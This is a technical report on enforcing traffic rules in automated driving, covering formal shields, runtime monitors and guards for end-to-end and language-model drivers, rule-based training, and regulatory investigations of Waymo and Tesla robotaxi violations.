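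An empty set proves that the car can't carry out the decision safely. A non-empty set is weaker evidence. The exact set is generally infeasible to compute, so Lin and colleagues compute a slightly larger one, which may contain states that the car can't reach. The long-term guarantee therefore depends on having an emergency manoeuvre ready, as in the work of Pek and Althoff.

In one test, a car was approaching a junction with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o, a model now long outdated, suggested three options in order: accelerating into the right-hand lane, moving there at the same speed, or slowing down in the current lane. SanDRA rejected the first two because they led to collisions, and accepted the third. When Lin and colleagues added three German traffic rules, SanDRA rejected the third option too. One rule requires a safe distance, which the car was going too fast to keep without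 braking abruptly, and another forbids abrupt braking without a reason.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to respond and a small local model took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible combinations of actions would have been faster than querying either model.

Lin and colleagues then tested SanDRA on simulated motorways, with 90 six-second runs for each version. DiLu is an earlier language-model driver without formal checks. The ranges cover three levels of traffic.

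| System | Runs without a collision | Steps free of collisions and rule violations (of 30) | Steps in emergency mode | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 8–12 | – | 95–117 m |
| SanDRA, most likely behaviour of others | 73–83% | 11–15 | 7% | 94–114 m |
| SanDRA, all possible behaviour | 100% | 13–17 | 4–8% | 86–114 m |
| SanDRA, all possible behaviour and traffic rules | 100% | 20–21 | 26–27% | 70–86 m |

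The car avoided every collision once the check covered everything that other vehicles might do. Compliance with traffic rules improved, but even the best version broke a rule in about a third of the steps. Most runs started with the car too close to the one in front, so it was already breaking the safe-distance rule before SanDRA made its first decision.

### Testing whether the world fits the model

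A shield's guarantee no longer holds once something happens that its model rules out. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues counts such an event as a win for the car, because the shield only has to work in worlds that fit the model. From then on, the shield permits every action. A monitor can at least detect the event.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) pairs a proof with a monitor of this kind. It deals with the hand-written Autoware code that steers the car along a planned path. For the proof, Ishii modelled this code as a much simpler controller that may choose any steering and acceleration within certain limits. Using the proof assistant KeYmaera X, Ishii proved that the modelled car stays in a narrow corridor on its way to the next point on the path and arrives at a speed within a set range. A second proof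 shows that the modelled car can always still reach that point.

The monitor checks whether the real software respects the limits in the model. Ishii ran Autoware on 163 routes through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using two simulators, and cut the recordings into several thousand short stretches. With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the car met all the model's conditions and reached its target in 83.9% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more realistic one. In every stretch where the car met all the conditions, it reached its target. This result is partly experimental, because the second proof shows only that some sequence of commands reaches the target, and Autoware might have chosen a different one.

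In the remaining 16% to 23% of stretches, the car started outside the model's conditions or violated one during the stretch, so the proofs don't apply. The proofs also don't cover collisions, because the model contains no other road users. Ishii ran the monitor on recordings of the drives and left using it to intervene for future work.

The model doesn't depend on how the controller picks its commands, so the same approach could work for a neural network. Ishii cites Prebet and colleagues, who built a safeguard for a neural driving controller with ModelPlex, which automatically derives the monitor from the proof.

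### What the guarantees assume

A shield can't keep a car away from a pedestrian who hasn't been detected. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no shield can ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, and Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view. A shield for an end-to-end policy therefore faces the same difficulty as a monitor in getting facts from sensor data. It can allow for known uncertainty by permitting only actions that are safe in every state the car might be in. For example, if the car in the grid might be 5 or 6 cells from the light, it has to brake. This doesn't help when the detector misses the pedestrian entirely.

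The proofs also assume limits on what other people do. In their experiments, Pek and Althoff set the top speed of pedestrians at 2 m/s, a brisk walk, so the model doesn't cover a child running into the road. The prediction adjusts when people exceed these limits, but by then it may be too late to stop. Pek and Althoff also assume that drivers behind the car keep a safe distance, so the proof still holds if the car brakes hard and a tailgater hits it. They argue that if a collision happens despite the checks, it can be shown that somebody else broke the traffic rules. This is useful in court but protects passengers less than the word "safe" suggests. Looser limits would protect passengers better, but the predicted regions would grow faster and the car would brake more often.

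Finally, the induction needs a safe state to start from and a safe action at every step. Mehdipour and colleagues describe "inevitable collision states", in which every possible trajectory ends in a crash. Another driver who cuts in illegally can put the car into one. The shield then has no safe action to permit, so it can only fall back on a preset action, such as braking, or on the least risky option, with no more proof of safety than a guard has.

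Conflicting rules can have the same effect when no crash is near, as they did for the car approaching the junction. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the requirements if no safe action exists. For traffic law, somebody has to decide which rule to relax. Designers also have to choose the state in which the emergency manoeuvre ends. Standing still is usually safe in a side street but not in the fast lane of a motorway, where Lin and colleagues suggest handing over to a formally verified cruise controller.

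### Caution and duties to act

Worst-case reasoning need not make a car much slower. Althoff told Tech Briefs that the 2020 safety module caused no loss of driving performance in simulations based on real drives through Munich. In SanDRA's motorway tests, most of the delay came from the traffic rules. Adding them to the version that considers all possible behaviour cut the distance covered by 16% to 25%, and the car spent about a quarter of its time in emergency mode. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the short gaps at the start of the runs, so the effect would probably be smaller for a car that had kept its distance from the start.

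A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every "never" rule about moving traffic. Blocking unsafe actions can't make it fulfil a duty to act eventually, because no unfinished drive can violate that duty. At a four-way stop, the car can always wait one more second and still go later, so a shield would never block the wait.

If the rule instead sets a deadline, such as moving off within ten seconds, the shield can block further waiting when time is about to run out. But moving off must then be safe whatever other road users do. If cross traffic might continue without a break, no shield can guarantee both safety and the deadline. Engineers would have to add an assumption to the model, for example that a gap always appears within eight seconds.

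When a duty has no deadline, a shield can still keep it achievable. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must eventually reach its destination. The shield can block any detour that would leave too little battery to get there, but whether the drone arrives depends on the policy. They note that it will arrive if the policy keeps trying random actions. This is normal in training but undesirable for a car on a public road.

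## Adding rules to end-to-end driving models

City traffic is hard to model, so researchers working with learned driving networks often do without the formal proof that a shield provides. They either add explicit rules to a trained policy and count the remaining crashes and rule violations, or build the rules into training.

### Repairing a planned trajectory

Sun and colleagues built REDriver, the forerunner of these guards, for the modular system Apollo. REDriver evaluates each planned trajectory against formulas for Chinese traffic law. If the predicted robustness falls below a threshold, it changes the plan, even if the plan still complies. The threshold allows for errors in the forecast.

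Their worked example is the car from the first section of this report, which approaches a junction as the light turns yellow and then red. The red-light rule from Article 38 applies only within 2 m of the stop line. Further away, the car complies automatically, and the robustness is its distance from that 2 m zone. REDriver evaluates longer and longer pieces of the plan:

| Plan up to | Distance to the line | Robustness |
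|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 44.00 m | 42.00 |
| 2 s | 30.66 m | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 19.17 m | 17.17 |
| 6 s | 8.15 m | 6.15 |

With a threshold of 10, the waypoint at 6 seconds is the first that needs repair. To find out what to change there, REDriver computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each variable on the robustness. The exact definition suits this badly, because a minimum or maximum depends on a single value and can switch abruptly to another. REDriver replaces both with smooth versions:

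```
smooth max(x1, ..., xn) = (1/a) · ln( e^(a·x1) + ... + e^(a·xn) )
smooth min(x1, ..., xn) = − smooth max(−x1, ..., −xn)
```

A larger constant a brings the smoothed value closer to the exact value. Sun and colleagues use a = 10. For the rule "always faster than 5 m/s" and speeds of 7.01, 6.13, 5.44 and 5.09 m/s, the exact robustness is 0.09 and the smoothed value is 0.087. The gradient is 0.97 with respect to the last speed, 0.03 with respect to the one before it, and almost zero for the others.

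In the red-light example, the gradient is 0.5 for the distance to the stop line, 0.5 for the distance to the junction and almost zero for everything else. REDriver divides the shortfall in robustness by the gradient, (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7, and moves the waypoint back 7.7 m. This raises the robustness to 13.85, well above the target of 10. Half the move would have been enough, because the stop line and the junction are in the same place and moving the car changes both distances.

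The repaired plan would make the car drive oddly. The other waypoints stay where they were, so the car would cover 3.3 m between the fourth and sixth seconds and 16.6 m in the next two, and it would still end up over the line on red. Sun and colleagues don't try to keep the plan consistent, which would mean largely rebuilding Apollo's planner. Apollo makes a new plan several times a second, so each repair only has to influence the car briefly.

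REDriver was tested in scenes where LawBreaker, a search tool from the same team, had made Apollo break the law. Of 14 rules or parts of rules, REDriver brought seven to a compliance rate above 50%. The simulator didn't support the other seven; for instance, it ignored the command to switch on the fog lights. The table shows how many of 100 runs complied with the traffic-light article at three junctions.

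| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, best threshold | REDriver, threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 81 |
| Single direction | 18 | 96 | 24 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 39 |

High thresholds work badly because many good trajectories have a robustness of 1. At the single-direction junction, REDriver changed 4% of plans with a threshold of 0.9 and 43% with a threshold of 1.0. Sun and colleagues picked the best thresholds from 13 values after seeing the results, so the results at those thresholds overstate how well the method works. The improvement at the T-junction could be due to chance.

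At the other two junctions, Apollo's fault was failing to go on green. REDriver's largest gains therefore came from enforcing a duty that Sun and colleagues had added to Article 38 when they formalized it.

### Limiting throttle, brake and steering

End-to-end networks have no messages for REDriver to intercept, but many output detected objects and a map of the scene alongside the driving command. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues used these outputs to attach a guard to TransFuser v6, a research network that drives from cameras, laser and radar. At each time step, the guard goes through three stages:

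1. It reads the network's object detections, its labelled bird's-eye map and its planned waypoints, along with the radar returns.
2. Five rules turn this information into limits on the command. The command consists of a steering value and a number u that combines throttle and brake, from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle).
3. If the network's command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the closest command that respects all of them.

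Four rules limit u. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth narrows the permitted steering as speed rises, so that the car doesn't skid. The red-light rule first computes the highest speed from which the car could still stop, and then compares it with the current speed v:

```
v_stop = √(2 · a · d)
limit on u = (v_stop − v) / c,   kept between −1 and 1
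```

Here d is the distance to the stop line minus a buffer, a is the braking rate and c is a scaling constant. With a at 5 m/s², d at 10 m and c at 4 m/s, v_stop is 10 m/s. At 9 m/s the limit is 0.25, so the network may use up to a quarter of the throttle. At 12 m/s the limit is −0.5, so the car must brake at half strength or more. If the network's prediction of a red light is uncertain, the guard applies a weaker limit.

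Each rule limits only one of the two numbers, so the closest permitted value of u is the lowest of the network's value and the four limits. These four rules can never conflict, because all of them slow the car down. For the same reason, the guard can't make the car move when it has a duty to, and it can't steer around an obstacle.

The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but applies it only to objects near the planned path. This avoids needless braking for parked cars and for oncoming traffic on a bend. The rule also uses radar to detect solid objects of any kind. In one scene, the network was accelerating towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the radar triggered the brakes.

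Fail2Drive, a benchmark in the simulator CARLA, stages each of 100 hazards twice, once with familiar objects and layouts and once with unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful routes | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The 15% gain in unfamiliar scenes that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report in their abstract is an increase of 10.6 percentage points. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%.

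However, the guard slowed the car. The share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 points. In one failure, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only stop the car until time ran out. On Bench2Drive, the guard lowered TransFuser v6's success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%, so about five times as many routes failed.

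Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. That seems right, but needless stops can also be dangerous on real roads. The scores without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while those with it come from the researchers' own runs, so part of the difference may be due to the set-up. They also tested only the complete guard, so each rule's contribution is unknown.

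### Rules from recordings and from failures

Three of TransFuser's five rules correspond loosely to traffic law, but rules can also come from driving data. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) extracted a formula from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives, without using any statute.

The recordings contain no labelled violations, so the researchers made bad examples by altering good ones. They raised the car's speed, for instance, or made it tailgate or run a red light. A search program, in which a language model proposes edits, then looks for the formula with the highest score:

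```
score =  mean robustness on the real drives
         − λ1 · mean of max(0, robustness) on the altered drives
         − λ2 · complexity of the formula
```

The best formulas are short and hold for real drives but not for altered ones. The search produced a rule to stop at red lights, a minimum clearance, a minimum time to collision, and speed caps that depend on the lane.

A mined rule's thresholds come from the data, but people have to supply the kinds of violation. Nukapotula and colleagues examined this with altered recordings of robots on pavements. Making the alterations up to 16 times larger moved the thresholds by a median of only 0.6%. The alterations had improved the formula's ability to detect movement violations such as speeding, but 90% of that improvement disappeared when all alterations to the robot's movement were left out. A mined rule also reflects the habits of the people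 in the recordings. If most of them exceed the speed limit, the mined speed cap will probably be too high.

The driver used to test the rules is built from Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model. About once a second, the model takes the front camera image and selects one of four actions, which are to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. The guard predicts the next five steps for each action. If the model's action would violate the formula and another road user is close, the guard substitutes the action with the highest robustness.

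On Bench2Drive, collisions fell from 14 to 4, red-light violations from 13 to 3, and infractions overall from 20 to 7. (The 20 can't be a simple sum, because 14 plus 13 is more than 20.) Completed routes fell from 32 to 30. Nukapotula and colleagues call this component a shield, but they don't prove that one of the four options is always safe. A guard that acts only when a road user is nearby would also let the car run a red light at an empty junction.

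In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules after watching a policy fail in one simulated car park. The policy sometimes drove out of the car park, braked too late beside streetlights, or alternated between throttle and brake after stopping. Their rule-based supervisor caps the speed at 7.5 km/h and brakes once the car is within 7.5 cm of the correct position along one axis. If the car reaches the edge of the car park, the supervisor stops it and then reverses it for 2.5 seconds.

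Successful attempts rose from 327 to 375 out of 384 (85.2% to 97.7%). Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the supervisor one at a time. The success rate fell to 93.5% without the rule for the final stop, 91.9% without the speed cap and 89.8% without the rule for the edge. In some of the remaining failures, the car overshot its bay and parked in another one.

The network had not trained on the 16 test bays, but the people who wrote the rules had seen it fail there. One rule contains a fixed coordinate from the simulator's map and would be meaningless in any other car park. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee safety or show that the approach would work elsewhere.

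### After the intervention

After a guard blocks a bad command, the car still has to get out of the situation. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that handles this recovery separately. A rule-based verifier scores each trajectory for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. If every proposal from the driving network fails, a vision-language model, Claude Opus 5, picks a recovery manoeuvre from a library that includes creeping forward, passing an obstacle and reversing. The verifier checks this manoeuvre too, and the model can revise its choice if it is rejected. The table shows the results on both versions of Fail2Drive as these parts are added one by one to SparseDriveV2, a research network.

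| Set-up | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks and a cautious fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better information about the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Same, with true scene data from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule checks alone removed 79% of collisions, but fewer routes succeeded because the car often had no alternative when its plan was rejected. With recovery manoeuvres, the car completed many more routes but had almost three times as many collisions as with the cautious fallback. The language model also takes seconds to respond, so it suits a stationary car better than a moving one.

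*AutoAgent0* tested simpler guards on the same network. In a smaller set of runs, braking according to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lowered success from 63.8% to 55.6%. TransFuser's guard, which uses a similar distance formula, raised success. It ignores objects away from the planned path, which may explain some of the difference, but the two systems also use different networks.

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a monitor that can transfer control from the end-to-end policy to a simple hand-written driving program. The monitor predicts all road users' movements three seconds ahead, using a map of the scene that a separate network computes from the camera images. The program takes over if the monitor predicts a collision or a missed stop signal in four of the last five frames, or if the car has stalled. It adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead and can plan a path around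 stationary obstacles. The end-to-end policy regains control after 20 consecutive frames without a hazard.

Argus raised the success rates of three older end-to-end networks on Bench2Drive from 14–17% to 33–40%. With true scene data from the simulator, success rates reached 39–52% and the stop-signal rule prevented all stop-signal violations.

Wang and colleagues also claim a formal guarantee that their hand-written driver never stalls and never runs into a vehicle ahead, assuming accurate perception and an accurate model of movement. Even with true scene data, though, about four collisions and half a stall per kilometre remained. Some of the collisions may fall outside the guarantee, but the stalls suggest that its assumptions often fail. Wang and colleagues also compared Argus with REDriver on Apollo, which succeeded on 12.7% of Bench2Drive routes with neither system, 30.5% with REDriver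 and 36.8% with Argus.

An intervention can also disturb the policy it is meant to help. Nukapotula and colleagues added a guard to a simulated robot whose policy keeps a memory of its recent actions. When the guard replaced an action, the memory no longer matched what the robot had done, and the success rate fell by 4.3 percentage points. The drop was 1.1 points when the guard favoured actions that had a high probability under the policy.

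In the car park, an intervention had the opposite effect. At the edge, the target bay disappeared from the parking network's internal map. After the intervention forced the car to reverse, the bay reappeared and the policy finished parking by itself.

| Guard | Where it gets its facts | What it can change | Where its rules come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDriver (Sun and colleagues) | Apollo's messages | Waypoints, speeds and lights | Chinese traffic law, with added numbers |
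| TransFuser guard (Patiño Idarraga and colleagues) | The network's own outputs and radar | Throttle, brake and steering | Three rules resemble traffic law, two come from physics |
| EvoPlan (Nukapotula and colleagues) | Signals such as speed and clearance | One of four driving actions | Recorded drives and artificial violations |
| Parking supervisor (Gao and colleagues) | The simulator's coordinates | The whole command | Failures in one car park |
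| Argus (Wang and colleagues) | A separate camera network | Who drives | Stop signals from law, the rest from safety and progress |
| *AutoAgent0* | A separate detector and a vision-language model | The whole trajectory | Mostly safety and progress |

REDriver is the only one of the six methods that enforces a statute translated into formal rules, and it requires a modular driving system. The guards for end-to-end networks cover only a few rules that are easy to state. None of the six methods' descriptions includes a rule for "right before left".

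### Putting the rules into training

A guard leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas training with a formula alters them. REDriver's smoothed robustness works here too, if the policy outputs a trajectory. Software evaluates the formula on that trajectory together with the recorded traffic. It then follows the gradient back from the formula to the waypoints, and from there to the weights. A typical loss, the number that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

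```
loss = distance from the human's trajectory + λ · max(0, m − ρ)
```

Here ρ is the smoothed robustness, m is the desired margin and λ is the weight of the rule. Suppose the rule is "always below 8 m/s" and the planned speeds are 7.5, 8.4 and 8.3 m/s. With exact robustness, training would correct only the 8.4. With the smooth minimum and a = 10, about 73% of the correction goes to the 8.4 and 27% to the 8.3, so training reduces both violations at once.

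Smoothing can also hide a violation. If a trace misses both halves of an "or" rule by 0.05, the exact robustness is −0.05, but the smooth maximum is about +0.02. A larger a reduces this error but again concentrates the correction on the worst moment.

Rewarding high robustness can also encourage bad driving. In the red-light example, robustness grew with the distance from the stop line, so a policy trained on that rule alone could score well by parking 100 m before every junction. The imitation term prevents this, but the two terms can conflict. If the recorded drivers tailgate, a policy that keeps a safe distance has a higher imitation loss, and when λ is small, tailgating gives the lower total loss.

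This kind of training is open-loop because the traffic is recorded. In closed-loop reinforcement learning, a simulator can evaluate the formula on each drive and use the robustness as the reward. This doesn't require a gradient through the formula, so the rule can use any information available in the simulator. Beirami and Islam cite Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, who put STL tasks directly into the reinforcement learning objective.

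One difficulty is that a single score at the end of a drive reveals little about which action caused a violation. Another is that many rules depend on the past. A policy can't learn to stop for three seconds at a stop sign if its input doesn't show how long it has been stopped.

Rewards for vision-language driving models tend to be simpler than temporal-logic formulas. AutoVLA, from 2025, learned partly from a driving score that combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. The verifier in *AutoAgent0* uses a similar score. These scores are rule-based in that a fixed program computes them, but they include very little traffic law. When AutoAgent0's developers ran tests on NavSafe-∞, a benchmark of photorealistic safety-critical scenes, AutoVLA succeeded in 29.5% of scenes and SparseDriveV2 in 48.8%. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison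 doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Good averages and single drives

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average reward, which can hide violations. Suppose one policy has a robustness of 0.5 on every drive, and another has 1 on nine drives out of ten and −3 on the tenth. The averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so training favours the second policy, even though it breaks the rule on every tenth drive. Heavier penalties for violations make this less likely, but a policy that rarely breaks the rule can still have the higher average if it earns enough reward elsewhere.

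The average driving score can barely change even when failures drop sharply. With TransFuser v6 in unfamiliar scenes, the guard cut the share of failed routes from 29.3% to 18.7% but raised the average score only from 79.5 to 80.0.

Beirami and Islam report a similar case from a simulated F-16 whose airspeed had to stay within 2% of a target for the last five seconds of a flight. One guard met the rule in 15 of 20 runs and another in 19, but they report the same average robustness, 0.017, for both. The first guard's average can't be right. No run can score above 0.02 under this rule, so with five failures in 20 runs the average can be at most 0.015. The difference in success rates doesn't depend on that average.

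### Training and guarding on the same policy

None of these studies trains one copy of a policy on a set of rules and enforces the same rules on another copy at run time. The F-16 study comes closest. Beirami and Islam say they kept the temporal-logic rule out of the reward and enforced it only during flight. But their reward gives a bonus whenever airspeed is within 5% of the target, which is the predicate in the basic version of their rule.

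Under normal conditions, the trained policy met that version of the rule in all 20 runs without a guard. Beirami and Islam then tightened the tolerance to 2% and added sensor noise, delays, a less familiar aircraft model and a sudden change of target. The policy alone met this stricter rule in 12 of 20 runs, and their best guard raised this to 19. Retraining the policy under the harder conditions might have helped as much as the guard, but they didn't try it.

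The evidence in driving is more indirect. BridgeDrive is a stronger research network than SparseDriveV2, so one can compare its success rate on Fail2Drive with that of SparseDriveV2 combined with AutoAgent0's rules and recovery manoeuvres.

| | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 74.0% | 52.7% |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| BridgeDrive alone | 95.0% | 75.0% |
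| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% |

BridgeDrive, the stronger driving model, did better alone in familiar scenes than the weaker SparseDriveV2 did with AutoAgent0, but worse in unfamiliar ones. BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 had the highest success rate in both. AutoAgent0 gets its information about the scene from BridgeDrive's detector and from extra detectors trained for pedestrians and obstacles, so SparseDriveV2 gained another network's perception as well as a set of rules.

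## Traffic violations by deployed robotaxis and how regulators check compliance

Since September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless robotaxis have driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo changed its software and issued a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is now investigating whether the fix worked.

### A rule that is easy to write down

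In Texas, drivers approaching a school bus that has stopped and switched on its stop signals must stop and stay stopped. With signals_on true while the red lights flash or the stop arm is out, the formula is short:

```
G( signals_on(bus) → ¬starts_passing(ego, bus) )
```

A car must never start to pass a school bus while the bus's signals are on, so a car that has stopped must wait until they go off. The rule has no vague term like "sufficient distance" that would require an invented number. It needs an exemption for a car that is too close to stop when the signals come on, as with a yellow light. Texas also exempts drivers on the far side of a divided road.

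A definition of "passing" a stopped school bus could miss some cases if it covers only cars behind the bus or facing it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 in which a Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the bus's left side past the stop arm.

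### The fix and the recall

NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred.

Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo traced the cited behaviour to a software release of 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

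Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, then wrote to Waymo about a letter citing 19 incidents in Austin, Texas. She asked whether the company had stopped operating at the times the letter requested, and whether it planned a recall. The Austin school district told Community Impact (2025) that it had recorded another violation after Waymo announced the fix. The district wanted the cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. The company said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect.

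Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them had the new software by then. A US recall formally declares a defect and its remedy, and doesn't require the vehicles to be brought in for repair.

The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026), but the total is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Austin's 19 incidents were already on record before the recall, so NHTSA probably knows of many later ones that are not public.

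Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is weak evidence of compliance, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it, and schools close for the summer. NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Without that number, nobody can calculate a violation rate from the incidents, or statistically bound it using the months without citations.

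### What went wrong inside the car

Waymo's explanation in the recall report amounts to a conflict between waiting for school buses and not obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. The software already had features to prevent obstruction, but they did not cause this conflict until the August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

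The remedy stops the software from prioritizing "don't obstruct" over "stay stopped for the bus". In a rulebook, that would mean swapping the ranks of two rules. Waymo does not specify whether engineers wrote the old priority into the code or the system learned it.

On this account, perception wasn't to blame, since the cars slowed or stopped for the buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a later case of a different kind, in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo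 car.

A guard enforcing the formula could have prevented the violations of autumn 2025 if it had correctly detected the bus's signals, because the formula applies regardless of why the car moves. The guard would have failed in January if it had used the agent's answer as the value of signals_on. A designer could make the car wait until its own detector and the agent both indicate that the signals are off, but the car would then sometimes wait needlessly.

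The causes of the other incidents after the fix are not public. NHTSA intends its new query to establish them.

### Tesla

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance system in October 2025. The inquiry covers about 2.9 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reports that the agency knew of 58 incidents at the time, including some in which cars ran red lights or drove in the wrong direction. By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports from its mandatory reporting scheme and 4 media reports that might be relevant. Electrek reported that the inquiry was still open in March 2026.

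A person supervises these cars and is supposed to intervene, so NHTSA is examining both whether the software responds correctly to signals, signs and lane markings and whether it warns the driver early enough.

A newer case, with much less evidence, concerns Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that they speed in school zones, which the agency received on 23 September 2026 and began to evaluate on 9 October. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and is based on three videos, with no crashes. In mid-October NHTSA had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

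This rule is also easy to formalise:

```
G( in_school_zone(ego) ∧ zone_active → v ≤ v_school )
```

The difficult predicate is zone_active. Depending on the place, a school zone applies at fixed hours, while lights flash, or when children are present.

### What the cases reveal about learned policies

Based on the companies' descriptions, Tesla's driving system is closer to a strictly end-to-end policy than Waymo's, which has a separate layer to validate trajectories.

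The Waymo case shows that a widely deployed system with learned components can break a clear rule, and that an update to one function can cause violations through another. It also shows the limits of testing before release, since the August software passed Waymo's checks despite the fault.

It does not establish that learning was the cause, since a hand-written planner with the same two rules in the wrong order would have made the same mistake. Waymo's recall report also does not mention the validation layer, which may have lacked a rule for school buses, received wrong information, or been absent from the September 2025 software. Each possibility would mean something different for the guards and monitors described earlier, and Waymo has published too little to tell which is correct.

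Even less can be inferred from the Tesla cases. A car might speed past a school because it learned from drivers who do, because it misread a sign or because its map was out of date, and three videos are not enough to determine which. The counts also can't be used for comparisons with human drivers or modular systems, because they are not rates.

### How the United States checks compliance

No US federal agency tests whether driving software obeys traffic law before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announces an audit of Tesla's certification of a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA is also revising its standards for automated vehicles, including those on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors.

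Once the cars are in use, NHTSA relies heavily on reports. Its standing order requires companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on in the 30 seconds before impact, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office about Tesla's data. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company notified NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. But the order covers only crashes, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone can go unreported.

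Other people's cameras partly fill this gap. The bus in the January case had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. They work much like a monitor for this one rule and don't require access to Waymo's software.

NHTSA can demand detailed information from a company when it suspects a defect. It asked Waymo for video of each incident, the car's planned paths, its predictions of other road users' movements, and an explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation. It also asked how Waymo assesses whether its cars obey traffic law, but it did not ask for a formal specification. A strictly end-to-end network might be unable to supply some of the requested material, because it need not produce separate predictions of what other road users will do.

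The usual outcome is a recall, and the remedy can be a restriction on driving instead of a repair. According to NHTSA, when Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways, the company limited freeway driving while it worked on a fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hand signals, like instructions from ferry staff, are hard to cover with a fixed list of predicates.

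### Approval before use in other countries

Britain, Germany and China require approval before automated vehicles go into service, and many countries apply UN technical regulations. None of the main British, German, Chinese or UN legal texts requires a temporal-logic specification or a mathematical proof, but they generally allow a company to submit either as supporting evidence, alongside test results and documentation.

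UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping on motorways, comes closest to a formula. It requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in, and adds numerical requirements of its own. If a slower car cuts in and holds its speed, for instance, the system must avoid a collision whenever

```
time to collision > v_rel / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s
```

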